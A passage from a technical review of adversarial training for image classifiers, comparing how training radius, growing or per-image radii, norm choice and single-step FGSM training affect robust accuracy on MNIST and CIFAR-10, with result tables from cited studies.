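where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, σ is the size of the noise and γ is the margin by which the noise alone can separate the training examples. With r = 12, γσ = 9 and a test radius of 3, the error is 2.3% after ordinary training, 15.9% after training at 3 and 30.9% after training at 4.5. A larger training radius makes the informative value look weaker, so the classifier relies more on noise that happened to fit the few examples it saw.

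Clarysse and colleagues saw the same effect with a neural network that distinguished land birds from water birds. With few training images, adversarial training against changes in lighting gave a higher robust error than ordinary training. This is a mismatch result, but it involves no sharp drop, because the two radii enter the formula in the same way and nothing special happens when they are equal. The condition on the number of examples also fails for a linear classifier on either main dataset, since MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 values and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 of 3,072.

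Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, found that if all input features are of one type, the difference in robust error between classifiers trained at any two radii shrinks in proportion to d/n, so the training radius stops mattering when data are plentiful. With several types of feature, it continues to matter. A large enough training radius removes the damage from attacks that mostly target features unrelated to the label, but for attacks on the features that determine the label, the best radius has to be found by tuning. In their formula, the extra error under attack is the integral of a smooth function from zero to a limit proportional to the test radius, so the error curve again has no break at the training radius.

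Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, derived the shape of the whole curve for two normally distributed classes. They found that the best training radius is typically larger than the test radius, especially when data are scarce. For a classifier that has already been trained, their result reduces to

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon_{\mathrm{te}}) = \Phi\!\left(a-b\,\frac{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{te}}}{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tr}}}\right),$$

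where training fixes a and b. The curve is a smooth S, and two points on it determine all the others, so published accuracies can be checked against it. Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 fits remarkably well. Its accuracies at 4/255 and 8/255 predict 26.2% at 12/255, 11.8% at 16/255 and 4.1% at 20/255, and the measured values are 26.6%, 12.3% and 4.7%. A deep network with ten classes doesn't meet the assumptions of the theory, so the match may be partly luck. But it means that a curve with no special point at the training radius is enough to describe the loss on CIFAR-10.

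The same calculation fails on MNIST. From the accuracies at 0.2 and 0.3, it predicts that the network trained at 0.3 will have about 85% accuracy at 0.4, but the measured accuracy is 0.22%.

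## Training with larger, varying or individual radii

If the training radius causes the drop in robustness, changing how training uses it should change the drop. Researchers have tried larger radii, radii that grow during training, a separate radius for each image and randomly drawn radii. On MNIST, some of these changes extend robustness far beyond 0.3 with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, large gains at large radii usually come with lower accuracy at small ones.

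### Why training fails at large radii

The simplest change is to train at a larger radius, but plain adversarial training fails when the radius is too large. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) retrained Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network at radii from 0.1 to 1.0, and training succeeded only up to 0.3. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* puts the limit at about 0.35. Ding and colleagues trained a working network at 0.4, but their network trained at 0.45 gives every image the same label. All of these are small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, so the limit depends at least partly on the training set-up.

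Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, explain how training can produce a classifier that gives the same answer for every image. They prove that the best weights for a linear classifier are all zero once the radius ε is large enough. With two equally common classes, a small weight w on one pixel raises the average score of the correct class by w times half the gap between the two class averages at that pixel, while the attacker lowers it by εw. Once ε exceeds half the gap at every pixel, any nonzero weight lowers the correct class's average score under attack, so the classifier does best by ignoring the image.

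The proof does not cover deep networks, but they start from small random weights, close to the point where the linear classifier gets stuck. Liu and colleagues tracked CIFAR-10 networks over their first 2,000 updates. At large radii the gradients were small, the weights hardly moved and the training error fell slowly. A ReLU network can also get stuck when every unit in one layer outputs zero on every image, because the layers before that layer then receive no gradient and the layers after it receive the same input for every image. Adversarial training favours such dead units because an attacker can't change their output.

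### Growing the radius during training

A network can avoid the bad starting region if training begins with a small radius. Ding and colleagues do this by raising the radius linearly over the first 50 epochs, so training with a final radius of 0.45 passes 0.3 at about epoch 33. The table compares the MNIST results, in per cent, with those of networks trained at one radius throughout.

| Training | Clean | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
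|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.3 | 98.96 | 97.90 | 96.00 | 91.76 | 0.22 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 96.64 | 94.69 | 91.57 | 86.49 | 77.47 |
| Fixed at 0.45 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 11.35 |
| Grown to 0.4 | 98.98 | 98.12 | 96.29 | 93.01 | 78.96 |
| Grown to 0.45 | 98.89 | 97.91 | 96.34 | 93.29 | 87.28 |

The network whose training radius grew to 0.45 matches the one trained at 0.3 at every radius up to 0.3, comes within a tenth of a point of it on clean images, and is 87 points better at 0.4. Training at 0.3 therefore achieved much less robustness than was possible. The comparison between fixed radii had suggested that robustness at 0.4 lowers accuracy by about five points at 0.3 and two points on clean images. These losses disappear when the radius grows during training, so they came from the difficulty of training and not from a conflict between the two radii.

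The figure of 87.28% is probably a few points too high. Attacks that used only the network's own gradients left accuracy at 90.60%, and adversarial examples made against other networks lowered it to 87.28%. Liu and colleagues, who likewise increased the radius to 0.4 during training on MNIST, also ran Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. Their network had 91.2% accuracy under 100-step PGD but 83.0% under Square Attack. With a constant radius of 0.4, these figures were 89.1% and 80.4%. Increasing the radius during training improved accuracy under every attack and made the result less sensitive to the learning rate.

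*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* starts from the weights of a network already trained at 0.3 and continues training for five epochs at a larger radius. Weights from ordinary training don't work as a starting point. The resulting MNIST network has 98% clean accuracy, and under 200-step PGD it has 94% accuracy at 0.3 and 90% at 0.4. The 90% may be too high, because the same attack left a network trained only at 0.3 with 15% accuracy at 0.4, while Ding and colleagues' attacks reduced their own network trained only at 0.3 to 0.22%.

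The same paper offers some evidence on why the starting point matters. It plots the training loss along a straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. From random weights, the curve is convex at small radii but stops being convex as the radius grows, so gradient steps may not lead to the good solution. From robust weights, the curve is close to convex. The loss at the original radius also stays low along the line, so training seems to move through networks that already withstand the smaller attack.

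The method's 80% accuracy at 0.5, an impossible score at that radius, fell to 30% when the researchers ran PGD with 1,000 steps of 0.01, and to between 14% and 20% when they used the gradient itself instead of its sign. The training attack had been too weak, and the network had learned to resist that attack instead of every change within the radius. The stronger attacks made little difference at 0.4.

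On CIFAR-10, increasing the radius during training lets networks train where a fixed radius fails, but greater robustness still comes with lower clean accuracy. The table gives Ding and colleagues' results, with test radii in units of 1/255.

| Training | Clean | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grown to 8/255 | 85.63 | 67.96 | 46.19 | 26.19 | 12.22 | 1.48 |
| Grown to 16/255 | 70.68 | 59.43 | 47.00 | 33.64 | 21.72 | 6.54 |
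| Grown to 24/255 | 58.36 | 49.05 | 41.13 | 32.10 | 23.76 | 9.66 |
| Grown to 32/255 | 38.80 | 26.16 | 24.96 | 23.22 | 19.96 | 12.92 |

Raising the training radius from 8/255 to 24/255 lowers clean accuracy by about 27 points and raises accuracy at 24/255 by 8 points. The large-radius method also loses clean accuracy as the radius grows. Continuing training from 8/255 to 16/255 gave a CIFAR-10 network with 75% clean accuracy and 32% at 16/255, while continuing to 32/255 gave 33% clean accuracy and 16% at 32/255. That study also tried several schedules that increase the radius during training on CIFAR-10, and none gave good robust accuracy.

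### A separate radius for every image

A growing schedule still applies the same radius to every image at any moment. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, the method Ding and colleagues propose, gives each image a radius equal to its current margin. It minimises

$$\sum_{i\in S^+}\max\{0,\;d_{\max}-m_i\}\;+\;\beta\sum_{j\in S^-}J_j,$$

where S⁺ contains the images the network currently classifies correctly, S⁻ contains the others, m is an image's margin, J is an ordinary classification loss and β sets the balance between the two sums. The constant d_max is the hinge threshold. A correctly classified image adds to the first sum until its margin reaches d_max and then adds nothing. A misclassified image has no margin to enlarge, so the network first has to learn its label.

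Ordinary gradient descent can't act on a margin directly, because the margin is the result of a search. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point, with a suitable step size, enlarges the margin. At the boundary point, the correct class ties with the highest-scoring other class. If the update favours the correct class there, the network labels the point correctly and the nearest misclassified point moves further out. In their analysis of fixed-radius training, lowering the loss is guaranteed not to shrink the margin only when the radius equals the margin, as it does here.

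In practice, each update works as follows:

1. Divide the batch into images that the network labels correctly and images that it doesn't.
2. Run PGD on each correct image, using the radius stored for it in the previous epoch.
3. Search for the boundary along the direction PGD found, halving the interval ten times. If PGD succeeded, search closer to the image. If it failed, search further out, up to slightly more than d_max.
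4. Store the distance found as the image's new radius. If it is below d_max, use the boundary point as a training example.
5. Update the weights using the misclassified images, the unaltered correct images (weight 1/3) and the boundary points (weight 2/3).

If d_max is 12/255, training perturbs an image with a margin of 3/255 by 3/255, and the size of the perturbation grows with the margin. Training uses an image with a margin of 15/255 only in its unaltered form.

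The unaltered images are included in training because, without them, the loss around each image became so flat that PGD had trouble finding the decision boundary. A network trained without them at d_max = 32/255 had 53.70% accuracy at 8/255 under attacks on its own gradients, but only 46.31% once Ding and colleagues added adversarial examples from other networks.

The next table compares MMA with other methods on CIFAR-10. The TRADES entry is a network that its developers released, so its architecture and training schedule may differ as well as its loss.

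| Training | Clean | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8/255 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 26.63 | 12.33 | 4.69 |
| Fixed at 16/255 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 33.64 | 22.73 | 13.37 |
| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.59 | 67.96 | 43.42 | 24.07 | 11.45 | 4.27 |
| MMA, d_max = 20/255 | 86.56 | 66.92 | 46.89 | 29.83 | 16.55 | 8.14 |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 31.49 | 18.91 | 10.16 |
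| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 33.04 | 18.23 | 8.34 |

With d_max = 32/255, MMA has nearly the same accuracy as the network trained at 8/255, both on clean images and at 8/255. Its accuracy is 2.9 points lower at 4/255, but 4.9 points higher at 12/255 and 6.6 points higher at 16/255. No network in the fixed-radius series combines those scores. MMA is also much less sensitive to d_max than fixed-radius training is to its radius. Raising d_max from 12/255 to 32/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4 points, while raising a fixed radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers it by 16. MMA keeps training an image that can't reach a margin of 32/255 at whatever margin it has, whereas fixed-radius training pushes the network to classify every image correctly at the full radius.

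TRADES is better than MMA at every radius from 4/255 to 12/255, by 6 percentage points at 8/255. Ding and colleagues say that TRADES gives up robustness to larger attacks in return, but the difference at larger radii is small. A second MMA network, trained from different random weights, scores 18.24% at 16/255, practically the same as TRADES.

MMA's scores at large radii also depend more on the choice of attack. At 16/255, attacks using the network's own gradients leave the d_max = 32/255 network with 30.01% accuracy, and examples from other networks lower this to 18.91%. For TRADES, the figures are 18.26% and 18.23%. Ding and colleagues argue that gradient masking is not the cause, because a gradient-free attack on 100 test images found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed. But 100 images is a small sample, and examples from other networks shouldn't beat an attack on the network itself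 by 11 points, so a better attack might lower MMA's scores further.

On MNIST, giving each image its own radius works no better than increasing a shared radius during training. MMA with d_max = 0.45 scores 98.95% on clean images, 92.59% under attacks of radius 0.3 and 85.24% at 0.4, slightly below the network whose shared radius was increased to 0.45. Ding and colleagues suspect that MNIST is easy enough for one radius to suit nearly every image. TRADES, trained at 0.3, is more accurate than both up to that radius, but its accuracy collapses beyond it.

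*Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) sets each image's radius according to how vulnerable the image is. It trains at half the usual radius for the first epochs before switching to the individual radii, because gradients are small early on when training starts with large radii.

### Why a vote of several networks fails on MNIST

On CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues' vote of five networks, each trained at a fixed radius, comes close to MMA, with 87.38% clean accuracy and 15.10% accuracy at 16/255. At 8/255 each of the five networks scores between 33% and 48%, so there are no networks with near-zero accuracy to dominate the vote.

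On MNIST, the vote does poorly because its members' accuracy drops sharply, and growing the radius hardly helps. At a test radius of 0.3, the members grown to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 score 0.00%, 5.53%, 90.09% and 93.01%, but the vote scores only 7.96%. An attacker who pushes the two weak members towards the same wrong digit can force a two-all tie, which the vote settles by comparing class probabilities. At a test radius of 0.4, three of the four members fail and the vote scores 0.00%, although the fourth member alone scores 78.96%. The vote would need a way to identify which members are reliable at the test radius.

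### Training slightly above the test radius

The networks whose training radius was grown to 0.4 and 0.45 did better than the one trained at 0.3, even when tested at 0.3. The same effect occurs on CIFAR-10 but is smaller. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ResNet-18 at every multiple of 1/255 up to 12/255 and tested each network with 20-step PGD. The best training radius was always larger than the test radius. They recommend "overdesigning", which means raising the training radius until the validation error starts to rise.

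| Test radius | Accuracy when trained at the same radius | Best training radius | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 77.85 | 4/255 | 79.08 |
| 4/255 | 65.46 | 8/255 | 68.50 |
| 6/255 | 55.59 | 10/255 | 59.12 |
| 8/255 | 48.77 | 12/255 | 52.53 |

The best radius may be larger than the last row shows, since 12/255 was the largest tested. The gains range from 1 to 4 points, but training with larger radii lowers accuracy on images altered by ordinary damage such as noise or bad weather. Average accuracy on these images peaks at 81.97% for a training radius of 2/255 and falls to 69.37% at 12/255.

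Hou and Liu seem to contradict this, since the best network in their grid is usually the one trained at the test radius. Part of this pattern comes from the grid itself, which only includes radii of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. No network was trained at a radius above 8/255, so none could beat the matched network there by training at a larger radius, and on clean images ordinary training does best, as expected. In the remaining 18 combinations of dataset, architecture and test radius, the matched network does best in 12 and the network trained at the next larger radius does best in 6. The grid also can't show whether a radius it leaves out, such as 3/255 or 5/255, would have been better.

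The two studies disagree at some of the test radii they share. At a test radius of 1/255, Sridhar and colleagues' ResNet-18 does best when trained at 2/255, while Hou and Liu's does 1.0 points better when trained at 1/255 than at 2/255. At a test radius of 2/255, training at 4/255 instead of 2/255 raises accuracy by 1.2 points in Sridhar and colleagues' study and lowers it by 0.7 in Hou and Liu's. The likeliest reason is a difference in when training stopped. Sridhar and colleagues used the best version of each network, which for the ResNet-18 came at epoch 76 of 200, while Hou and Liu trained for 200 epochs. If Hou and Liu tested the final weights, robust overfitting would have lowered accuracy most at the larger training radii. The scores fit this explanation, because at a test radius of 8/255 the ResNet-18 trained at 4/255 gets 36.20% in one study and 36.57% in the other, but the one trained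 at 8/255 gets 48.77% in Sridhar and colleagues' study and only 43.10% in Hou and Liu's. Stopping early may also have held back Sridhar and colleagues' networks at small radii, since their ResNet-18 trained at 1/255 has 88.25% clean accuracy and Hou and Liu's has 93.09%.

Results from Ding and colleagues, who also picked their networks using held-out images, support overdesigning. Among their fixed-radius CIFAR-10 networks, the one trained at 12/255 performs best at 8/255, and the one trained at 20/255 performs best at 12/255. The best training radius is therefore probably somewhat larger than the test radius, but the gain is small enough that training for too long can erase it.

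This effect differs from the MNIST drop. Adversarial training secures margins on training images, but many test images end up with smaller ones. Training with a larger radius leaves some room for that reduction.

### Random radii and a network that takes the radius as input

Hou and Liu's own method, the threat-conditional network, draws the training radius at random and also supplies it to the network. The network turns ε into a list of sines and cosines at random fixed frequencies, and a small added network turns that list into two numbers for each channel of a layer, a scale Γ and a shift B. The layer's output F(x) then becomes

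$$(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon))\,F(x)+B(\varepsilon).$$

The same main weights therefore serve all radii, and the adjustments add 4.6% to the number of parameters. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the training radius is zero with probability 3/7, and 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255 with probability 1/7 each. The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD, with test radii in units of 1/255.

| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Clean | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Average |
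|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 | 69.79 |
| Random radius, no radius input | 87.59 | 83.78 | 78.58 | 67.01 | 39.21 | 71.23 |
| Conditional, input matches the attack | 93.85 | 87.46 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 | 74.66 |
| Conditional, input always 8/255 | 87.44 | 83.73 | 79.58 | 69.80 | 45.16 | 73.14 |
| Conditional, input always 0 | 93.85 | 86.60 | 74.50 | 44.93 | 11.68 | 62.31 |

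At every test radius except 8/255, training with random radii alone works better than training at 8/255. The conditional network does better still, and when its input radius matches the attack radius, it beats the best fixed-radius network at every test radius except zero.

But the row with matching inputs combines points from five robustness curves, because each radius input makes the network a different classifier. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's radius has to choose one input in advance. With the input at 0, clean accuracy is 93.85% and accuracy at 8/255 is 11.68%. With the input at 8/255, the figures are 87.44% and 45.16%. No setting gives both 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% accuracy at 8/255. Hou and Liu acknowledge that the network needs the radius as an input and leave the problem of an unknown radius to future work.

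Leaving the input at 8/255 is the realistic option, and it works well. Average accuracy is 1.5 points lower than with matching inputs, but accuracy at 4/255 is 3.4 points higher. At 4/255, setting the input above the attack's true radius helps, much as overdesigning does.

Stronger attacks remove most of the advantage. Under AutoAttack, the conditional networks beat every fixed-radius network only at 1/255, although Hou and Liu write that the conditional network matches or beats the best fixed-radius network at every radius under all their attacks. At 8/255, the conditional ResNet-18 scores 25.28% under AutoAttack, against 31.29% for the one trained at 8/255. For the WideResNet-28-10, the scores are 24.47% and 37.51%. PGD evidently misses more adversarial examples on the conditional networks than on the fixed-radius networks.

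The results are weakest on Tiny-ImageNet, even under PGD. The conditional WideResNet scores 68.48% on clean images, close to the ordinary network's 69.84%. At 8/255 it scores only 21.82%, while the network trained at that radius scores 39.61% and the one trained at 4/255 scores 33.59%. One possible cause is that the sampling devotes much of the training to clean images and little to the largest attack.

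Hou and Liu also tested at radii not used in training. At 5, 6 and 7/255, with its radius input set to the next larger training radius, the conditional ResNet-18 scores 64.04%, 57.63% and 51.35% on CIFAR-10, about 3 to 4 points above the network trained at 8/255. These radii are all below 8/255, the largest in training, so the experiments don't show how a conditional network performs beyond its training range, where the MNIST networks collapse.

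### Consequences for the explanations

The threshold explanation best fits the finding that robustness reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on MNIST. On MNIST, a brightness threshold close to 0.5 would protect against attacks of up to 0.45 with almost no loss of accuracy, and increasing the radius during training helps the network reach that solution. No such solution exists for photographs like those in CIFAR-10.

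Using too large a radius early in training explains the failures at 0.45, but not the loss of robustness beyond the training radius. MNIST networks whose radius grew to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 during training still lose most of their accuracy within 0.1 beyond their final radius.

MMA could test whether the drop occurs because the loss stops rewarding larger margins, since its hinge threshold sets the margin at which that happens. If this explanation is right, a threshold of 0.3 on MNIST should produce a collapse just past 0.3, as a fixed radius does. Ding and colleagues did not test this, because they used only a threshold of 0.45 for L∞ attacks. In L2, their MNIST network with a threshold of 2.0 loses 27 points of accuracy between radii 1 and 2 and 62 points between 2 and 3, or 2.3 times as many. This ratio is 2.6 for the network trained at a fixed radius of 2.0, and 1.7 for the MMA network with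 a threshold of 4.0. The threshold therefore somewhat affects how much faster accuracy falls past radius 2, but replacing the fixed radius with individual ones hardly changes it.

None of these experiments tests the role of high confidence, because they all use a loss that rewards full confidence in the correct label, whether the radius is fixed, growing, individual or random.

The data limit how much the MNIST curve can improve. Accuracy at 0.4 is a partly dubious goal, because people gave most of the hand-edited digits a new label at that radius. No classifier can exceed 11.35% accuracy at 0.5, so the network whose training radius was increased to 0.45 must lose about 76 percentage points between 0.4 and 0.5. A network that is robust up to 0.4 therefore can't have a gradual curve like those on CIFAR-10, and better training can only move the drop closer to 0.5.

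## Fitting the norm, the attack method and the benchmark radius

For adversarial training, a researcher chooses the radius, the norm that measures it and the attack that generates the training examples. The evaluation usually uses the same radius and often the same norm. Networks can fail when any of these settings changes, and researchers have called each kind of failure "overfitting". But the failures have different causes, and a network can have one without the others.

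### Training against one norm

Schott and colleagues concluded that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network overfits to the L∞ norm. The network keeps 88% accuracy at an L∞ radius of 0.3, but only 35% at an L2 radius of 1.5. Its median L2 distance to an adversarial example is 1.4, not much more than the 1.1 of an ordinary network. In L0, adversarial training made the network less robust. Changing four pixels is enough to fool it on a typical image, compared with nine for the ordinary network. When an attacker can change 12 pixels, its accuracy is 0% and the ordinary network's is 19%.

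Part of this is geometry. An L2 change of length r can alter a single pixel by as much as r, so resisting every L∞ change of 0.3 guarantees nothing against L2 changes longer than 0.3. With an L2 radius of 1.5, an attacker can turn two black pixels completely white. A low brightness threshold also helps the attacker. If the network ignores pixels darker than 0.3, the same radius can push 25 black pixels up to the threshold, compared with only nine if the threshold is 0.5. A threshold just above the training radius would therefore weaken the network against both L∞ changes larger than 0.3 and L2 changes.

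Maini and colleagues ran the same comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks trained against PGD in a single norm, and for a network trained against all three norms together. The radii for L∞, L2 and L1 are 0.3, 2.0 and 10 on MNIST, and 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the attacker may use whichever norm succeeds on each image.

| Dataset | Trained against | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Any of the three |
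|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ | 90.3 | 13.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| MNIST | L2 | 0.4 | 69.2 | 43.4 | 0.4 |
| MNIST | All three | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | All three | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

On MNIST, the L∞-trained network is about 56 points less accurate under L2 attacks than the L2-trained network. On CIFAR-10 the difference is 4 points, so robustness carries over from L∞ to L2 almost completely at these radii. It doesn't carry over to L1 attacks, under which the L∞ network has 16.0% accuracy and the L2 network 46.6%. CIFAR-10 networks can therefore be specialised to a norm even though their accuracy doesn't drop suddenly at the training radius. These comparisons depend on the radii, since there is no natural way to match a radius in one norm with a radius in another.

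### Why robustness in two norms can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that in a simple model no classifier can be robust in both L∞ and L1. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,d,$$

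where η shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The theorem covers L∞ attacks of radius 2η and L1 attacks of radius 2. Every classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, which is what it would get by always giving the same answer.

The reason is that the two attacks can make opposite classes look alike:

1. Take an input with label +1. The L∞ attacker lowers every weak feature by 2η, which moves their average from η to −η. The strong feature stays as it was, so it is +1 with probability p₀.
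2. Take an input with label −1. The L1 attacker spends the whole allowance of 2 on flipping the sign of the strong feature, which is now +1 with probability p₀. The weak features still average −η.
3. The two altered inputs now have exactly the same distribution but different labels. Whatever share of the first kind a classifier gets right, it gets the same share of the second kind wrong.

With 100 weak features, η = 0.2 and p₀ = 0.95, a classifier that reads only the strong feature has 95% accuracy under L∞ attacks. Under L1 attacks it has 0%, because the attacker can flip the strong feature whenever that feature is right. A classifier that adds up the weak features has 2.3% accuracy under L∞ attacks and 96.4% under L1 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar but slightly weaker result for L∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts of an image.

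They stress that their data are much simpler than real images, so the theorem doesn't prove that MNIST or CIFAR-10 has such a conflict. Their experiments suggest a smaller conflict on these datasets. On MNIST, networks trained and tested in a single norm have 91.1% accuracy in L∞, 78.5% in L1 and 71.8% in L2. If the norms didn't conflict, one network could reach 71.8% against an attacker who chooses among them. A network trained on whichever of the three attacks raised the loss most reached 52.4%. On CIFAR-10, with only L∞ and L1, the same method gave 61.1%, compared with the 66.2% possible without a conflict.

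Some of the shortfall on MNIST came from the training method. Maini and colleagues trained the network listed at 58.4% in the table with an attack that tries a step in each norm at every iteration and keeps the step that raises the loss most. When they trained networks by running the three attacks separately, the best result was 42.1%.

Training against several kinds of attack can also fit the network to those particular kinds. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against both L∞ changes and rotations with shifts. It had 83.8% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one kind of change for each image, but 62.6% when the attacker could combine a weaker version of each. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding figures were 65.7% and 56.0%.

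They also explain why gradient attacks overestimate the L2 and L1 robustness of MNIST networks trained in L∞. A black pixel lies below the threshold of a thresholding filter, so it has no gradient. An L2 attacker could push a few pixels over the threshold, but the gradient doesn't show which ones. As a result, the L∞ network has a lower loss against gradient-based L2 and L1 attacks than networks trained on those attacks, although it is much less robust in both norms. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the attack's search fail, and training with only one gradient step is especially prone to this.

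### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Training with FGSM instead of PGD takes a fraction of the time, because each adversarial example needs only one gradient step. But in what is called catastrophic overfitting, the network's accuracy under multi-step attacks can fall to almost zero partway through training while its accuracy under FGSM rises. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, define it as overfitting to the weaker attack and distinguish it from overfitting to the training images, because accuracy collapses on both training and test data. Unlike robust overfitting, it happens suddenly.

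The collapse happens roughly as follows:

1. FGSM moves every pixel by the full radius, so training checks the network only at that one distance along the attack direction.
2. The network learns to be right at that distance. On the way there, a new decision boundary forms and encloses a region where the network is wrong.
3. The full-length step now jumps over this region and lands where the label is correct again. A shorter step in the same direction would have fooled the network.
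4. Training continues on examples that no longer fool the network, which is close to ordinary training. Nothing in the loss pushes the network to remove the region.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found this new boundary by plotting cross-sections of the networks' decision regions. They also trained with a single step of DeepFool and saw a different kind of collapse, in which no new boundary formed but the attack's steps became too short to fool the network.

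Whether the collapse happens depends strongly on the radius. The next table gives the accuracy of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The training and test radii are equal and given in units of 1/255. N-FGSM adds strong random noise before the single step and doesn't clip the result.

| Training and test radius | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65.99 | 54.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
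| N-FGSM | 66.06 | 53.94 | 44.36 | 36.73 | 30.45 |

Each entry in the FGSM row belongs to a different network, so the row isn't a single network's robustness curve, and its sharp drop marks the radius at which training starts to fail. That radius doesn't depend on the dataset alone. A VGG-16, an older convolutional design, still has 44.0% accuracy under 50-step PGD after FGSM training at 8/255, but its accuracy collapses when the training radius is 10/255. The radius is also larger for RS-FGSM, a variant that starts from a random point in the box. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli cite experiments in which FGSM failed above 6/255 and RS-FGSM above 9/255. When they removed the clipping step from RS-FGSM, training worked up to 11/255.

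Testing below the training radius distinguishes this failure from the MNIST drop. The networks below were all tested against 50-step PGD with 10 restarts at 8/255. GradAlign is a penalty that keeps the gradient pointing in the same direction throughout the box.

| Training radius | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 46.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 48.12 | 50.23 | 46.46 |
| GradAlign | 48.14 | 50.60 | 46.67 |

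The network trained with RS-FGSM at 12/255 has no robustness at 8/255, well inside its training radius. Overfitting to the training radius doesn't explain this, because a network overfitted to 12/255 would do well at 8/255, just as an MNIST network trained at 0.3 does well at 0.2. The other two methods avoid the collapse and gain about 2 points from training at 12/255, the same benefit that multi-step training gets from a slightly larger radius.

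*SORA* introduced the name "epsilon overfitting" for what happens along the FGSM direction. After the collapse, a network trained at 8/255 has low accuracy under an FGSM step of 2/255 and surprisingly high accuracy under a step of 6/255. The network has fitted the length of the step, so *SORA* varies it. Each pixel gets a random step length, and the upper limit on that length grows when the gradients before and after the step agree. Despite the similar name, epsilon overfitting is nearly the opposite of overfitting to the training radius. An MNIST network trained at 0.3 resists all changes smaller than its radius, while a collapsed network resists the large step and fails on smaller ones.

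### When the collapse begins

The collapse has early signs. *SORA* tracks the agreement between the gradients before and after the attack step, which adds almost no computation because training computes both anyway. In one FGSM run, this measure started to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few training examples become "abnormal" before the collapse, meaning that the attack step lowers their loss when it should raise it. Penalising changes in these examples prevented the collapse.

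Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of a CIFAR-10 network at short intervals during FGSM training at 8/255. Accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, and the main fall took 75 batches. Images whose correct class had the smallest lead at the start of this period tended to fail first. In one stretch of 100 batches, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

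Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along the way, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Reducing the training loss therefore does little to bring back the robust weights. After the collapse, accuracy under a weak three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, so a quick test can miss the failure.

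This suggested a repair that takes little compute: reset the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan added the reset to a stronger single-step method that had collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. None of four runs with the reset collapsed, although Pan calculates that this result is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the running average drifts there too.

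The starting weights matter too. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, took a transformer that already had robust training on one dataset and used FGSM to adapt it to others. It didn't collapse at 4/255 or 8/255. Training took a quarter of the time PGD needed, and the network was on average 0.39 points less robust than with PGD at 4/255 and 1.39 points less at 8/255. When they adjusted all the weights on a dataset of 256 object categories, problems began at 12/255 and were serious at 16/255. When they adjusted only the final layer, training was stable even at 32/255. So a large radius makes collapse more likely but doesn't cause it unless the network is also free to bend its decision boundary within the box.

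Wei and colleagues link the collapse to their explanation of robust overfitting, because the network loses almost all the features that several classes share. This explanation fits the timing, but losing those features could as easily be a consequence of the collapse as its cause.

### Rankings that depend on one radius

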